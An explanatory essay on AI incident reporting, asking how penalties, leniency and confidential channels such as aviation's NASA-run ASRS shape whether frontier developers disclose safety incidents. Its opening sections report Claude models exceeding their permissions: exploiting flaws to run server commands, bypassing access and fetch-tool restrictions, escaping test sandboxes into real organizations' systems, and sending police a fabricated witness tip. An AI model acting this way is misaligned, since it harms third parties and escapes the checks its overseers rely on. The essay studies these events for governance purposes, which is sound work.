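# How penalties affect what AI developers disclose about safety

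## What do AI developers know that regulators need, and what do they risk by reporting it?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test these models before release, use them internally and hold the records of what the models did. If something goes wrong during testing or internal use, a regulator usually finds out only if the developer reports it. But reporting can expose the developer to a fine, a lawsuit or damaging news coverage. Penalties for the failure itself therefore discourage reporting, while penalties for concealing it give developers a reason to come forward.

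An episode from October 2026 illustrates the choice. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended, both during tests and during the company's own use of it. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone, worked around restrictions on data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), a Claude model sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, written as if by a witness.

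Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It could choose whether to tell the website owners, the government, or the public. Publishing everything would have shown attackers weak spots in other people's systems, and organizations involved had asked not to be named. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency, and published an account with no names and less detail than it otherwise would have given. According to IANS, the disclosure prompted a White House directive for AI firms to secure their systems.

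### What only the developer can see

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during hacking exercises that should have had no internet connection. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

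Developers can miss incidents in their own records. In August, while assembling transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which included a fourth break-in, from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A regulator probably could not have found the January case without the company's records and its willingness to search them.

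Governments sometimes discover safety problems through their own testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models, ran 43 cybersecurity tests on Claude Mythos 5 with internet access switched on. In nine of them, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. The institute published a report on August 4, and Anthropic, the model's developer, followed in October with its analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic could not have hidden the incident by staying silent. But 43 tests are a tiny sample compared with the data the developer holds.

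Developers have less of an information advantage over regulators once a product is in public use. Users and victims then know part of what happened, and monitoring software misses a good deal. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Regulators depend most on developers' candor, meaning prompt, complete and accurate disclosure, for what happens before release and inside the company.

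### Hazards, near misses and harm events

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), the policy researchers Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim sort failures by how close they came to doing damage. The definitions below follow theirs.

- A hazard is something about the system itself, a capability or a condition, that makes harm possible, such as a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
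- A hazardous situation is a hazard in an environment where it could cause harm, such as the same model after public release.
- A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, generally thanks to some circumstance beyond the system's control.
- A harm event is an event in which the system did cause harm.

Near misses and harm events are incidents, while hazards and hazardous situations are conditions that may exist for years without anything happening. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* gives a fairly clear example of near misses. A review of internal tests found misconfigured test environments that models had used without compromising any outside system. The police tip is harder to classify. It injured nobody, as far as Anthropic could tell, but a false tip in a murder case can waste a detective's time.

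A dangerous finding is a test result showing, before any incident, that a model has a hazardous capability or tendency. An incident may leave evidence with those it affected. But as Wei and Heim point out, a hazard that has not yet led to harm or a close call can be discovered only through deliberate testing. The developer does much of that testing, so a dangerous finding is easier to withhold than an incident.

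The definitions of "incident" that Sidhu and colleagues compared disagree on whether unrealized harm counts. Two public collections of reported cases include it: the AI Incident Database covers "near harm" events, and the AIAAIC Repository in effect does too. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, restricts "AI incident" to harm that occurred and uses "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Some of these hazards are what Wei and Heim would call near misses. Laws tend to be narrower still. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires realized harm, and California's "critical safety incident" mostly does, with an exception for certain models that deceive their developer.

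These differences matter because companies tend to report only what the definition requires. Wei and Heim cite work by Kesari (2023) on US state laws that required companies to give notice of data breaches but exempted encrypted data. Companies did not report breaches of encrypted data even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A developer subject only to a realized-harm definition could likewise obey the law without ever reporting a near miss.

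### Why an event without harm is worth reporting

Serious accidents are rare, so an industry that studies only those learns slowly. Near misses can have the same causes and are much more common. Wei and Heim cite a 2016 hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues, in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate that near misses in hospitals are up to 300 times as common as harm events.

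The hospital percentages from Mansouri and colleagues cover only incidents connected with MRI scanning at one academic medical center. A trade-press summary, Applied Radiology's *Improving quality*, gives a different split, with three quarters of the incidents causing no harm, one quarter causing temporary or minor harm, and ten cases of death or of permanent or major harm. Most incidents were harmless on either count. A broader study, *Descriptive Epidemiology of Safety Events at an Academic Medical Center*, covers 31,817 events reported over three years. Only 0.1% of them caused moderate or severe harm, while 77.3% reached the patient with minimal or no detectable harm, 10.8% were near misses in the stricter hospital sense of an error that never reached the patient, and the rest were unsafe conditions.

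At a South African hospital the pattern was reversed. Of 200 incidents in *Nature and type of patient-reported safety incidents at a tertiary hospital*, 72.5% were harmful and 9.5% were near misses. Few of the harmless mistakes there were probably written down, since only 0.43% of admissions produced any report, while the American center with 31,817 events logged about 30 for every 100 admissions. The comparison is rough because the two hospitals sorted harm differently, but the share of near misses in a regulator's files probably reflects people's willingness to report at least as much as danger.

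Nobody has a comparable ratio for AI, and Wei and Heim say their argument depends on AI resembling healthcare or other industries in this respect. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries track near misses as part of their detection systems, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

The 2026 break-ins give one reason to think early warnings would help. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, and in all four a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, according to Anthropic. If someone had caught the January case at the time, fixing the misconfiguration would presumably have prevented the three later ones.

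### Who can receive a report, and what it can cost

Apart from the people directly affected, a developer has roughly four possible audiences.

- The public, which includes everyone who could learn from the event and also customers, journalists and potential plaintiffs. The developer cannot take a publication back.
- A regulator, which can order changes and, depending on the law, impose fines.
- A neutral body with no power to punish. NASA has this role in US aviation, where it runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).
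- Other developers, who may well have the same fault in their own systems but are also competitors. Antitrust law may complicate this kind of sharing.

Wei and Heim found that individuals and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top reasons for not reporting. A report to a regulator can start an investigation, with subpoenas for documents and testimony, and can become evidence in a private lawsuit. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if the law protected those reports from discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. The survey measured what physicians said they would do, which is weaker evidence than a change in their actual reporting.

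Developers that report also face risks outside the courts. Customers may leave, and the press may lead with the break-in rather than the company's candor. Axios published *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) on the day of the July disclosure. Work may also stop. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it first saw signs of trouble, and a long halt would delay model releases because it treats those evaluations as a critical step in releasing a model. It later built a system that detects and blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment, as it reported in August. A company that took the problem seriously but fixed it quietly would have faced much of the same lost time and extra work.

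A regulator can remove only some of the risks of reporting. It can promise not to fine a company that comes forward, but it can't guarantee that customers will stay, and it usually has no power to stop a private plaintiff from suing. The benefits of reporting go largely to others, including competitors who can fix the same fault without the embarrassment. So even a regulator that never punished anyone should expect to hear about fewer near misses than would be useful. Wei and Heim think penalties for failing to report may be effective where reporting is mandatory. Such penalties have little force, however, if the regulator cannot discover the omission.

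### Reporting for learning and reporting for accountability

The consequences for whoever files a report depend largely on the reporting system's purpose. A learning system collects reports to help companies and regulators prevent future accidents, while an accountability system collects them to hold someone responsible, through corrective orders or penalties, and to deter carelessness.

Wei and Heim considered 22 industries and kept nine with well-documented reporting systems: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They used the literature to identify seven dimensions on which such systems differ, classified existing systems along them, and looked for common or best practices. They did not themselves measure which designs brought in more reports or prevented more accidents.

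| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability for harm |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the risk has materialized | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, or mandatory by law |
| Anonymity | Open; confidential (only trusted recipients know the sender); anonymous (only the sender knows) |
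| What follows a report | Sharing with trusted parties, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action |

Wei and Heim conclude that a reporting system can serve both learning and accountability in theory but rarely does in practice, because the two goals often call for opposite design choices. For example, companies will not report directly to a regulator through a voluntary system meant for learning if the regulator can fine them for what they report. Wei and Heim suggest that a government wanting both may need separate systems, such as a voluntary channel for industry and another through which citizens' complaints can trigger audits. They also describe a consensus in the literature that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss, because no harm resulted. That reasoning is open to challenge, since a company may have acted recklessly and avoided harm only by luck.

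Wei and Heim's claim that systems rarely combine learning and accountability is based on earlier work on patient safety and aviation, not on a count. They classified every system as one or the other, so they could not have identified one that was both, and they acknowledge that real systems may not divide so neatly. Some of their entries suggest overlap. They class two voluntary programs of the US Federal Aviation Administration as learning systems but list regulatory action as a possible result of a report. Accountability can reduce harm directly, too. Kesari also found that mandatory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred unsafe practices.

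The tension seems real, and proposals for AI have mostly not dealt with it. In 2023 and 2024, Wei and Heim reviewed 30 articles on AI incident reporting and found that only three addressed all seven dimensions they considered. Eighteen did not specify whether reporting would be mandatory, 14 did not say what the recipient would do with a report, and 21 did not discuss whether the reporter's identity would be protected.

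## When does a heavier penalty make a company report less?

A heavier penalty makes companies report less if those that come forward face much the same penalty as those that get caught, and more if it falls mainly on those that kept silent. Economists and lawyers have studied the choice between reporting and silence since the early 1990s, mostly in cases of pollution and corporate crime.

### The cost of reporting and the cost of silence

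The calculation uses five quantities.

- r is the penalty for a company that reports.
- f is the full penalty for a company that stays silent and that the authority later catches.
- c is the other cost of the event becoming known, such as lawsuits and bad publicity.
- k is any extra penalty for concealment.
- p is the probability that the event comes to light if the company stays silent.

Reporting costs r + c for certain. Silence costs f + c + k with probability p, and otherwise nothing. A company that cares only about its expected cost therefore reports if

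r + c ≤ p(f + c + k).

The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars, with f = 1 and p = 0.1 throughout.

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leniency (r = 1, c = 0, k = 0) | 1 | 0.1 | Silence |
| Reduced penalty (r = 0.1, c = 0, k = 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | Neither |
| Reduced penalty, costly publicity (r = 0.1, c = 20, k = 0) | 20.1 | 2.1 | Silence |
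| No penalty, costly publicity (r = 0, c = 20, k = 0) | 20 | 2.1 | Silence |
| Heavy penalty for concealment (r = 0.1, c = 20, k = 180) | 20.1 | 20.1 | Neither |

In the first row, the penalty is $1 million whether or not a company reports, so a company that reports expects to pay $1 million, while one that doesn't expects to pay $100,000. Doubling the penalty for both would widen the gap from $0.9 million to $1.8 million. Cutting the penalty to $100,000 only for companies that report would make the expected penalties equal, and any lower figure should lead a company to report.

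Lawsuits and publicity change this a good deal. If they cost the company $20 million, waiving the last $100,000 of its fine cuts its total cost by only about half a percent. With r at 0.1, staying silent is cheaper unless the chance of discovery exceeds about 0.96 or the concealment penalty reaches about $180 million. Waiving the fine entirely lowers those thresholds only to about 0.95 and $179 million.

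Solving the inequality for r shows that the largest penalty a company would accept for reporting is p(f + k) − (1 − p)c. In the $20 million case without a concealment penalty, this maximum is −$17.9 million, which means the regulator would have to pay the company to report. The law professors Arlen and Kraakman (1997) advise against such payments in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* because a company could encourage wrongdoing by its staff, profit from it, and then collect the reward for reporting it.

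A near miss may break no law. In that case r and f are both zero, so the regulator has no penalty to waive and leniency cannot encourage reporting. The company reports only if c ≤ p(c + k). Without a penalty for concealment (k = 0), this condition holds only if c is zero or discovery is certain (p = 1). A confidential channel could help by lowering c.

The relevant p is the chance that the particular event will be discovered, given what the company already knows about it, and it can vary a lot. For the incident in the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, p was 1. For the break-ins that Anthropic found in its test records, p was presumably much lower, and Anthropic published anyway. Reporting may also bring benefits that the inequality leaves out, such as goodwill or help with a fix, which can be treated as a lower c for companies that come forward.

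### Charging reporters the expected penalty

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that leniency can encourage reporting without making violations more common. They start from an older model by the economist Gary Becker, in which checking everybody is too expensive, so the authority checks a fraction of people and sets the penalty high to compensate. Each person decides whether to commit a harmful act, and some gain more from it than others. Without self-reporting, people commit the act if their gain is at least pf, the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it.

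Now suppose the authority keeps p and f the same but imposes a guaranteed penalty of r = pf on anyone who confesses. Violators pay the same on average as before, so the same people commit the act. But they have no reason to hide it, and the authority no longer needs to examine those who have confessed.

Suppose an authority oversees 1,000 factories, of which 200 dump waste illegally. If it inspects 10% of them at random and fines each violator $1 million, it will make 100 inspections, catch about 20 violators and collect about $20 million. If it instead charges just under $100,000 to any factory that confesses, all 200 should confess, and it will collect almost the same amount. It then inspects 10% of the remaining 800, which saves 20 inspections, and it learns of about 180 violations it would otherwise have missed. Nobody pays the $1 million penalty, but nobody would confess without that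 penalty and the inspections that back it up.

Kaplow and Shavell then relax several assumptions, and most of the results favor self-reporting.

- People who dislike risk will accept somewhat more than pf to be rid of the uncertainty.
- Inspectors make mistakes. If they wrongly clear one violator in five, the reporter's penalty in the example has to fall from $100,000 to $80,000. Self-reporting still saves money, and its advantage grows with the error rate.
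- Processing reports and collecting payments costs money. If that cost is high and inspections are cheap, self-reporting may not be worth having.
- Violators may confess to something minor to avoid questions about something serious. The best scheme then examines people who report nothing most often, people who admit a minor act less often, and people who admit the worst acts not at all.

The last result implies that a developer reporting a small incident should still face some chance of an audit, even though AI regulators might be inclined to leave alone developers that have disclosed something.

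The size of the discount should depend on how much the authority already knows. Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large reduction for someone who confesses when the police have little evidence and a small one when the case is nearly complete. This favors prompt reporting. They also note that an early report of a toxic spill can make it easier to limit the damage, a benefit their model doesn't include.

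In the model everyone confesses, and Kaplow and Shavell offer three explanations for why this doesn't happen in practice. Actual discounts may be too small, which they thought in 1994 was often the case. Some violators underestimate the penalty or the chance of discovery, or don't realize they have broken a rule. Others know that detection is unlikely in their own case, so a discount based on the average probability of detection won't persuade them to confess. The third explanation seems especially relevant to frontier developers, which can often judge better than any regulator whether an event inside the company left traces outside it.

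The model also leaves out c. It assumes that a person who confesses pays only the penalty and trusts the authority to impose nothing more. For a company worried about lawsuits and losing customers, r = pf is too high to encourage reporting, and as the table shows, even r = 0 may be too high.

### When a company pays for what it finds

Unlike Kaplow and Shavell's violators, who generally know what they did, a company often doesn't know what happened inside it, and how hard it investigates depends partly on the penalty for what it finds. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen raised this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). Under US law, a company is generally liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it tried to prevent them. Monitoring employees deters some wrongdoing, but it also makes the government more likely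 to learn about the rest.

Arlen and Kraakman illustrate this with a company whose employees commit five violations if nobody monitors them, each with a one in five chance of detection. With a penalty of F per violation, the company expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F, or F. Monitoring reduces the violations to three but raises the chance of detection to one in two. The company then expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × F, or 1.5F, plus the cost of the monitoring. It is better off not monitoring, however large F is, and a larger F makes monitoring even less attractive.

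Monitoring doesn't always backfire. In a variant of the example, monitoring cuts the violations to two and raises the chance of detection to one in three, so the expected penalty falls from F to two thirds of F. Suppose the penalty is three times the harm from one violation, so that with monitoring the expected penalty per violation equals the harm. Monitoring then saves the company the equivalent of one violation's harm, but it spares everyone else the harm from three. Some monitoring that is worth its cost to society will therefore not be worth it to the company.

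These examples concern employees who break the law deliberately and can be deterred by fear of punishment. A developer that monitors its AI models, by contrast, reduces incidents mainly by finding and fixing faults. In both cases, monitoring lowers the company's expected penalties only if it prevents enough incidents to make up for the ones it exposes. For the same reason, a developer might decide not to test a model for a dangerous capability at all.

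Arlen and Kraakman favor two levels of penalty. A company that fails to monitor, investigate or report as it should pays a default penalty, while one that does all three pays a much lower residual penalty, still large enough to cover the expected harm. They oppose excusing the second company entirely because they think a company that pays nothing for the harm it causes will do too much of the harmful activity and too little to prevent harm in ways that courts cannot easily check.

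A company benefits from reporting only if the default penalty is at least the residual penalty divided by the chance that the government detects a violation the company already knows about. This is the reporting inequality without c and with the concealment penalty included in the default penalty. If the government would detect 80% of such violations, the default penalty needs to be only 1.25 times the residual penalty, but if it would detect 10%, the default penalty has to be ten times as high as the residual one.

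A penalty that large may exceed what a company can pay. Arlen and Kraakman cite Mark Cohen's finding that 35.7% of the organizations convicted of federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 could not afford even to compensate for the harm. A legal cap on fines creates a similar problem for wealthy companies. Once the default penalty reaches the cap, the only way to keep the ratio is to lower the penalty for companies that report, and below some point that weakens deterrence.

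Courts also have to judge whether a company monitored well enough. Arlen and Kraakman argue that this is easier than it sounds, since a court only has to decide whether some further measure would have been worth its cost. But courts have little past practice to guide them on AI. If the penalty discount is all or nothing, a developer that doubts it will meet the monitoring standard may give up on its other duties as well. For such cases, Arlen and Kraakman suggest separate discounts for monitoring and for reporting.

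Since 1991, US sentencing guidelines have offered reduced fines to companies that have compliance programs, report their crimes and cooperate. In *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, Arlen (2012) argues that the reductions are too small, especially for large companies whose managers were involved, where the government most needs help. Crimes at publicly held companies lasted as long after the guidelines as before, which fits the argument but is indirect evidence, since the length of a crime depends on much besides self-reporting. The Sentencing Commission's records show about one convicted company a year that had reported itself, but this figure is also hard to interpret because the records are incomplete and prosecutors may have spared many of the companies that came forward.

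Prosecutors moved toward larger rewards. From 1999 the Justice Department encouraged prosecutors not to charge companies that behaved well after a crime. It later started a pilot program for foreign bribery, the first to reserve specific benefits for companies that report themselves. Arlen thought even this program did not go far enough.

### Why a company may not believe a promise of leniency

All of these schemes require the company to believe the authority's promise of leniency, which creates a commitment problem. A regulator has good reason to promise leniency before an incident, because it wants reports. Once it has a report, it may be under pressure to punish somebody, and keeping the promise means giving up a fine it could easily collect. Companies can foresee this, so even a regulator that fully intends to keep its word may get no reports.

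Even a small doubt that a regulator will keep its promise of leniency can stop a company from reporting. Suppose a regulator promises to waive a $1 million fine if the company reports, the chance of discovery if it stays silent is 10%, and there are no other costs. If the regulator breaks its promise, the company pays the full fine. The company should report only if it puts the chance of a broken promise at 10% or less. If the regulator instead promises to reduce the fine to $50,000, that limit falls to about 5%.

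One response is a use limit, a rule that bars the authority from using a report as evidence against the company that made it but lets the authority prove the same facts from other sources. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that companies would rely on it. They find it hard to believe that officials who know from a report that a violation took place would ignore this and laboriously build a case from outside. Even if the authority followed the rule, the report could help it find other evidence, because it would know where to look. If a report raises the chance of independent proof from 10% to 30%, a company facing a $1 million fine has an expected fine of $300,000 if it reports and $100,000 if it doesn't.

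A stronger rule would keep a company's findings out of every legal proceeding, as some US states did for environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman object that this also stops the authorities from using the findings against the employees responsible, which removes much of the findings' value as a deterrent. A rule that barred using the findings against the company, but not against its employees, would avoid this problem if companies trusted it.

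"The authority" is also rarely a single body. A prosecutor can recommend leniency and a judge can decline to give it. Arlen points out that US judges have discretion over whether to follow the sentencing guidelines, so a company cannot be sure what it would pay with or without a report. Some companies that reported themselves were convicted anyway. An AI developer that reports to one regulator may likewise face legal action from another agency, a foreign government or a private plaintiff that never promised it leniency.

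A reputation for keeping promises would help. Arlen and Kraakman conclude that a company can build one with its own staff only if the relationship has no fixed end and the staff can check what the company did. Regulators seem able to meet the same conditions. There are few frontier developers, they would deal with the same regulator for years, and they would probably hear of a broken promise. But the officials who made the promise will eventually leave, and it would be hardest to keep after a serious incident, when leniency is least popular. A discount written into law is harder to go back on than one in an enforcement policy. Going back on it would be harder still if reports went to a body that cannot punish anyone and is not allowed to pass them on.

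Developers also have a commitment problem. A company can promise to investigate and report every incident, but once an incident has happened, a report can no longer prevent it and may only increase what the company pays. In Arlen and Kraakman's first example, suppose the employees believe the company's promise to monitor them and commit three violations instead of five. If the company really monitors, it expects to pay 1.5F plus the cost of monitoring. If it only pretends to, it expects to pay 0.6F. The employees can work this out too, and may stop believing the promise. A published commitment to report incidents is therefore weak evidence of what a developer will do, unless breaking it has consequences for the developer.

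### Which penalties suppress candor and which encourage it

Where a leniency rule cuts the penalty by a percentage, a heavier penalty can either encourage or discourage reporting. Leaving c and k aside, a company reports if the share of the penalty it would still pay is no larger than the chance of discovery. Suppose the discount is 50% and the chance of discovery is 10%. Raising the full penalty from $1 million to $10 million raises the cost of reporting from $0.5 million to $5 million, and the expected cost of silence from $0.1 million to $1 million. The heavier penalty discourages reporting because it widens the gap between the two. With a 95% discount, reporting would cost $0.5 million after the increase, half the expected cost of silence, so the heavier penalty would encourage it.

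A large enough penalty can in principle outweigh bad publicity too. If the discount is 95%, the chance of discovery is 10% and other costs are $20 million, the full penalty would have to exceed $360 million before reporting cost the company less, on average, than staying silent. Few regulators could impose a penalty that large for an incident that did little damage.

A company that reports an incident usually gets no reduction in private damages. If an unreported incident has a 10% chance of being discovered, each extra $1 million the company would owe once the facts are known adds $900,000 to the expected savings from staying silent. Damages still compensate victims and give developers a reason to prevent incidents, so this isn't an argument for abolishing them. But a regulator's leniency will seem small to a developer that expects a large lawsuit.

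Penalties for concealment always favor reporting, because only silent companies pay them, but their effect depends on the chance of discovery. If that chance were 1% instead of 10%, the concealment penalty would have to be nearly $2 billion to make the company with $20 million in other costs report, even with its fine waived. If audits or whistleblowers raised the chance to 50%, a $19 million penalty would be enough.

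If a concealment penalty applies only to what a company knew, the company has a reason to know less. It could keep poor records or leave an odd result unexamined, then truthfully say it had nothing to report. A company can't avoid Arlen and Kraakman's default penalty this way, at least where a court can recognize inadequate monitoring, because the penalty applies to failing to look as well as to hiding what was found.

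## How did aviation persuade pilots to report their own mistakes?

US pilots began reporting their mistakes in large numbers in 1976, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped collecting the reports and gave the job to NASA, which had no power to punish anyone. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) ever since. Denmark later passed a law that protected people who reported and fined those who didn't.

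### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On December 1, 1974, high winds at Washington National Airport forced TWA Flight 514 to divert to Dulles. When the plane was about 44 nautical miles away, a controller told the crew they were "cleared for the approach". The captain took this to mean they could descend at once to 1,800 feet. The chart required at least 3,400 feet on that stretch, and the controllers assumed the crew was keeping its own distance from the ground. The plane hit a ridge about 25 nautical miles west of Dulles, and all 92 people on board died.

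Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That January, United had started an internal program that let pilots report incidents anonymously and without being punished. After receiving a report of the incident, the airline warned its pilots that "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own. It did not inform other airlines, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, a chapter in a National Academies book.

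Wider reporting might not have prevented the crash, because the FAA already knew about the ambiguity. The US Air Force had questioned the procedure in 1967, and TWA had warned the FAA in a July 1970 letter that the confusion could end in disaster. The FAA sent its controllers a cautionary notice that December and canceled it the following June. United also told the FAA about its crews' confusion, but the agency "didn't know what to do with the information", as Linda Connell, a later director of ASRS, recalled in *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview with the pilots' association AOPA. Still, the crash investigation did find that people were staying silent, as witnesses testified that pilots and controllers had kept unsafe conditions to themselves because they feared punishment.

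### The move from the FAA to NASA

The FAA started a reporting program in spring 1975. It promised not to use reports against the people who sent them, and to waive discipline for anyone who reported promptly, unless the event involved a crime, an accident, recklessness, willful misconduct or gross negligence. According to Connell, the program had received no reports after six months. The Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, told the FAA that someone else would have to receive them. Reynard, also writing as director of ASRS, recalls in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* misgivings about letting an enforcement agency collect such sensitive information. The FAA may have intended to keep its promises, but pilots could not verify that.

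NASA took over on April 15, 1976, and received 1,464 reports in the first quarter (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*). This is good evidence that the recipient matters, but other things changed too. James Dow, the FAA's deputy administrator, had insisted on strong immunity for reporters, so the protection offered may have improved. Pilots, controllers and airlines also helped design the system through an advisory committee, which an ASRS paper distributed as FAA's *NASA Reporting* describes as a major factor in its success. The FAA had signed its agreement with NASA in August 1975, less than four months after launching its own program, so some pilots may have been waiting for the new one.

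### What happens to a report

Suppose an airline pilot accidentally climbs above the altitude a controller assigned. The pilot fills in a form, online or on paper, with a strip at the top for a name and contact details. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and Reynard describe what happens next.

1. NASA stamps the report with the date and time, and two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a crime, NASA forwards it to the Justice Department and the FAA, and if it describes an accident, to the accident investigators and the FAA. In both cases it leaves the name on.
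2. If the report points to a hazard that could catch somebody else, the analysts send an alert, without identifying details, to an organization that can fix it.
3. The analysts pick out some reports for closer study. They may telephone the pilot to ask what happened and why, but they may not check the story with anyone else.
4. They delete the names of people and companies and anything else that could identify the pilot. Airports often appear in the database as "ZZZ".
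5. NASA returns the strip to the pilot as proof of filing, keeps no copy and destroys the original report.
6. The edited version goes into a public database. Only about 7% of reports got that far as of 2018, according to AOPA.

The system is confidential rather than anonymous so that NASA can telephone pilots who file reports. NASA keeps a pilot's name only briefly, and the FAA never sees it. NASA has not breached a reporter's confidentiality since it took over the system, according to FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the current rules.

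Removing names from reports protects pilots well because thousands of them fly similar planes on similar routes. It would protect a frontier AI developer less, since a detailed account of a model breaking out of a test environment might well identify the company.

### What the pilot gets in return

A pilot who reports gets a waiver and a limit on how the report can be used. The limit is set by a federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, which bars the FAA from using ASRS reports "or information derived therefrom" in enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents. This partly answers Arlen and Kraakman's objection that officials could use a report to find other evidence. An FAA inspector who never receives the report also cannot use it as a lead.

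The FAA can still learn about the same event from radar data or a controller, and then it may act. This is where the waiver comes in. Under the 2021 circular, the FAA will impose neither a civil penalty nor a suspension of the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a criminal offense, an accident, or an FAA action under 49 U.S.C. § 44709 that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
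- In the five years before the event, the FAA had not found in any enforcement action that the person broke aviation law or regulations.
- The person proves that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

Even when the FAA waives the penalty, it may still make a formal finding that the pilot broke a rule, and that finding disqualifies the pilot from another waiver for the next five years. The circular does not rule out revoking the pilot's certificate.

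Pilots get a much better deal than the companies in the reporting inequality. A company that reports to a regulator makes discovery certain, whereas a pilot who reports to NASA doesn't change the FAA's chance of finding out and avoids the penalty if it does. If that chance is 10% and a suspension would cost $10,000 in lost pay, staying silent costs $1,000 on average, while filing takes some time and perhaps a stamp. A heavier penalty makes filing more attractive because the report protects the pilot from it.

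The FAA gives up some deterrence in exchange for these reports. The circular doesn't require pilots to file before the FAA finds out, so a pilot whom a controller has just reprimanded can file that evening and still get the full waiver. Kaplow and Shavell would allow that pilot only a small reduction in the penalty. The loss of deterrence is probably modest, since the waiver covers only inadvertent violations, which penalties are less likely to prevent, and a pilot with a recent violation on record can't use it.

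The FAA narrowed the waiver in July 1979, after a controversy over whether reporters should have any immunity from discipline, and wrote the use limit into regulation the same year. Reynard thinks the original waiver would eventually have ended the program, and that a reporting system could start without a waiver but not without a use limit. This is an experienced director's judgment, and ASRS's record can't be used to test it because the program has always had both. The use limit does have the firmer legal footing, since the waiver is still a policy in an advisory circular, which does not have the force of law.

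### Fifty years of reports

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. By 2023 it was receiving 8,841 a month, and in the first half of 2025 about 11,000, according to the *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from ACSF, a charter aviation safety group. The total had passed 2.3 million by April 2026, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Many people who file don't need the waiver, because their reports involve no broken rule. Connell put the share of such reports at about 42%.

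Inspectors were unlikely to look for some of the reported hazards. Pilots flying over the California desert reported blinding glare from the mirrors of a solar power plant that the FAA had approved. ASRS issued an alert, the reports reached the state's energy commission, and the mirrors' resting position was eventually changed to send less light into the sky. In 2023, an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles International Airport led the airport to enlarge and move a painted X that showed where planes should not go. Another alert that year revealed that a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart gave different directions for circling at a waiting point. NASA credits ASRS with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and other distractions during critical parts of a flight.

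ASRS can't order anyone to fix a problem, so its alerts depend on cooperation. Billings and colleagues counted 130 alerts and 108 responses in the first quarter, and in 70 of those cases someone was taking action.

The number of alerts has grown more slowly than the number of reports. In the first quarter, ASRS issued one alert for every 11 reports. From 2014 to 2023, it received about 928,000 reports and issued about 1,560 alerts, or one for every 600. The early reports may have included a backlog of hazards that pilots had known about for years, and many later ones probably describe familiar problems. Funding may also limit the number of alerts, since Connell said in 2018 that it had been flat since 1997. Either way, we should not expect ten times as many reports to reveal ten times as many hazards.

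The number of reports is also a poor measure of how safe flying is. It fell by 39% in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, presumably because the pandemic grounded so many flights. Reports to ACSF's own program for charter operators' staff fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, and ACSF suggested seasonal effects, better safety and lower participation as possible reasons. These explanations call for different responses, but the count alone can't distinguish between them.

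ASRS reports are not a random sample, because people choose whether to file. NASA warns that near collisions may look more common in one area than another only because pilots there know more about ASRS. It also notes in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports. NASA treats the number of reports about a type of event as a minimum for how often it happens. That minimum is often enough to show that a problem exists, but it can't show whether the problem is getting worse.

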